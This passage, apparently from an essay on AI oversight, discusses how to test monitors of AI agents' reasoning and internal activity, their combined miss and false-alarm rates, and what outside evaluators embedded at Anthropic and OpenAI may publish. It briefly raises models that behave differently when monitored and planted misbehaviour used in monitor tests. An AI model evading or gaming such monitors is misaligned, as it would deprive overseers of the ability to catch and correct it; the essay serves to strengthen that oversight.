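Using two monitors together is sensible because the second can catch what the first misses, as happened when NIST combined four face algorithms. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of incidents and a monitor of internal activity misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of incidents get past both. If the activity monitor misses every incident that the reasoning monitor misses, 20% still get past both. A developer has to test both monitors on the same incidents to find out how much their failures overlap.

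Henry argues that reading a model's internal activity could help with models that behave differently when monitored, because it doesn't depend on what they write. That may be right, but few people have tested this attack route. An error rate for monitors of written reasoning shouldn't be used for monitors of internal activity, just as a test with masks doesn't show how well a liveness detector catches injected video.

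False alarms matter as much here as in misuse safeguards, although here they burden the company's own staff. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff have to review 1,000 false alarms a day. If there are also ten real incidents a day and the monitor catches eight, fewer than one flag in 100 is real. Tired reviewers may then dismiss the real ones, so a test that measures only the monitor's output could overstate how many incidents the company catches.

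### What outside evaluators may publish

The public can't run these tests because the monitors and many of the models are internal, so it depends on outside evaluators and on what their agreements allow them to publish. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like" access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic can't veto the conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

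In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their own agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

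| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company can withhold | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
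| What evaluators can still disclose | That the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Under these terms, an AI evaluator can publish a conclusion that the company dislikes. In this respect they are much better than the terms in biometrics, where the vendor controls who sees the full report and failures usually stay private. Their weak point is the evidence behind the evaluator's conclusion.

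METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows how large the gap can be between an assessor's conclusions and the evidence it can publish, although it concerns the speed of AI research and not monitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this at the top and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

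Redactions don't always remove this much. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, includes a similar statement.

The restriction Transluce faces on internal-only models is more serious for agent monitors, because the main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. If Transluce found a problem with such a model, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

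Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

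OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable, because a published weakness in a monitor could help attackers, including models later trained on the report. But the evaluator then needs to give results for both the version it first tested and the repaired one. Otherwise the monitor will appear to have passed on the first attempt.

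More access alone won't make the results comparable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a new assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which would be a good place to try a liveness-style report. Before the test begins, they could agree on a list of figures that OpenAI may not redact, such as the share of internal use that the monitor covers, the false alarm rate, the number of runs and the miss rate for each kind of planted misbehaviour (under a neutral label if necessary). This would prevent OpenAI from deciding which of those figures are confidential after seeing the results.
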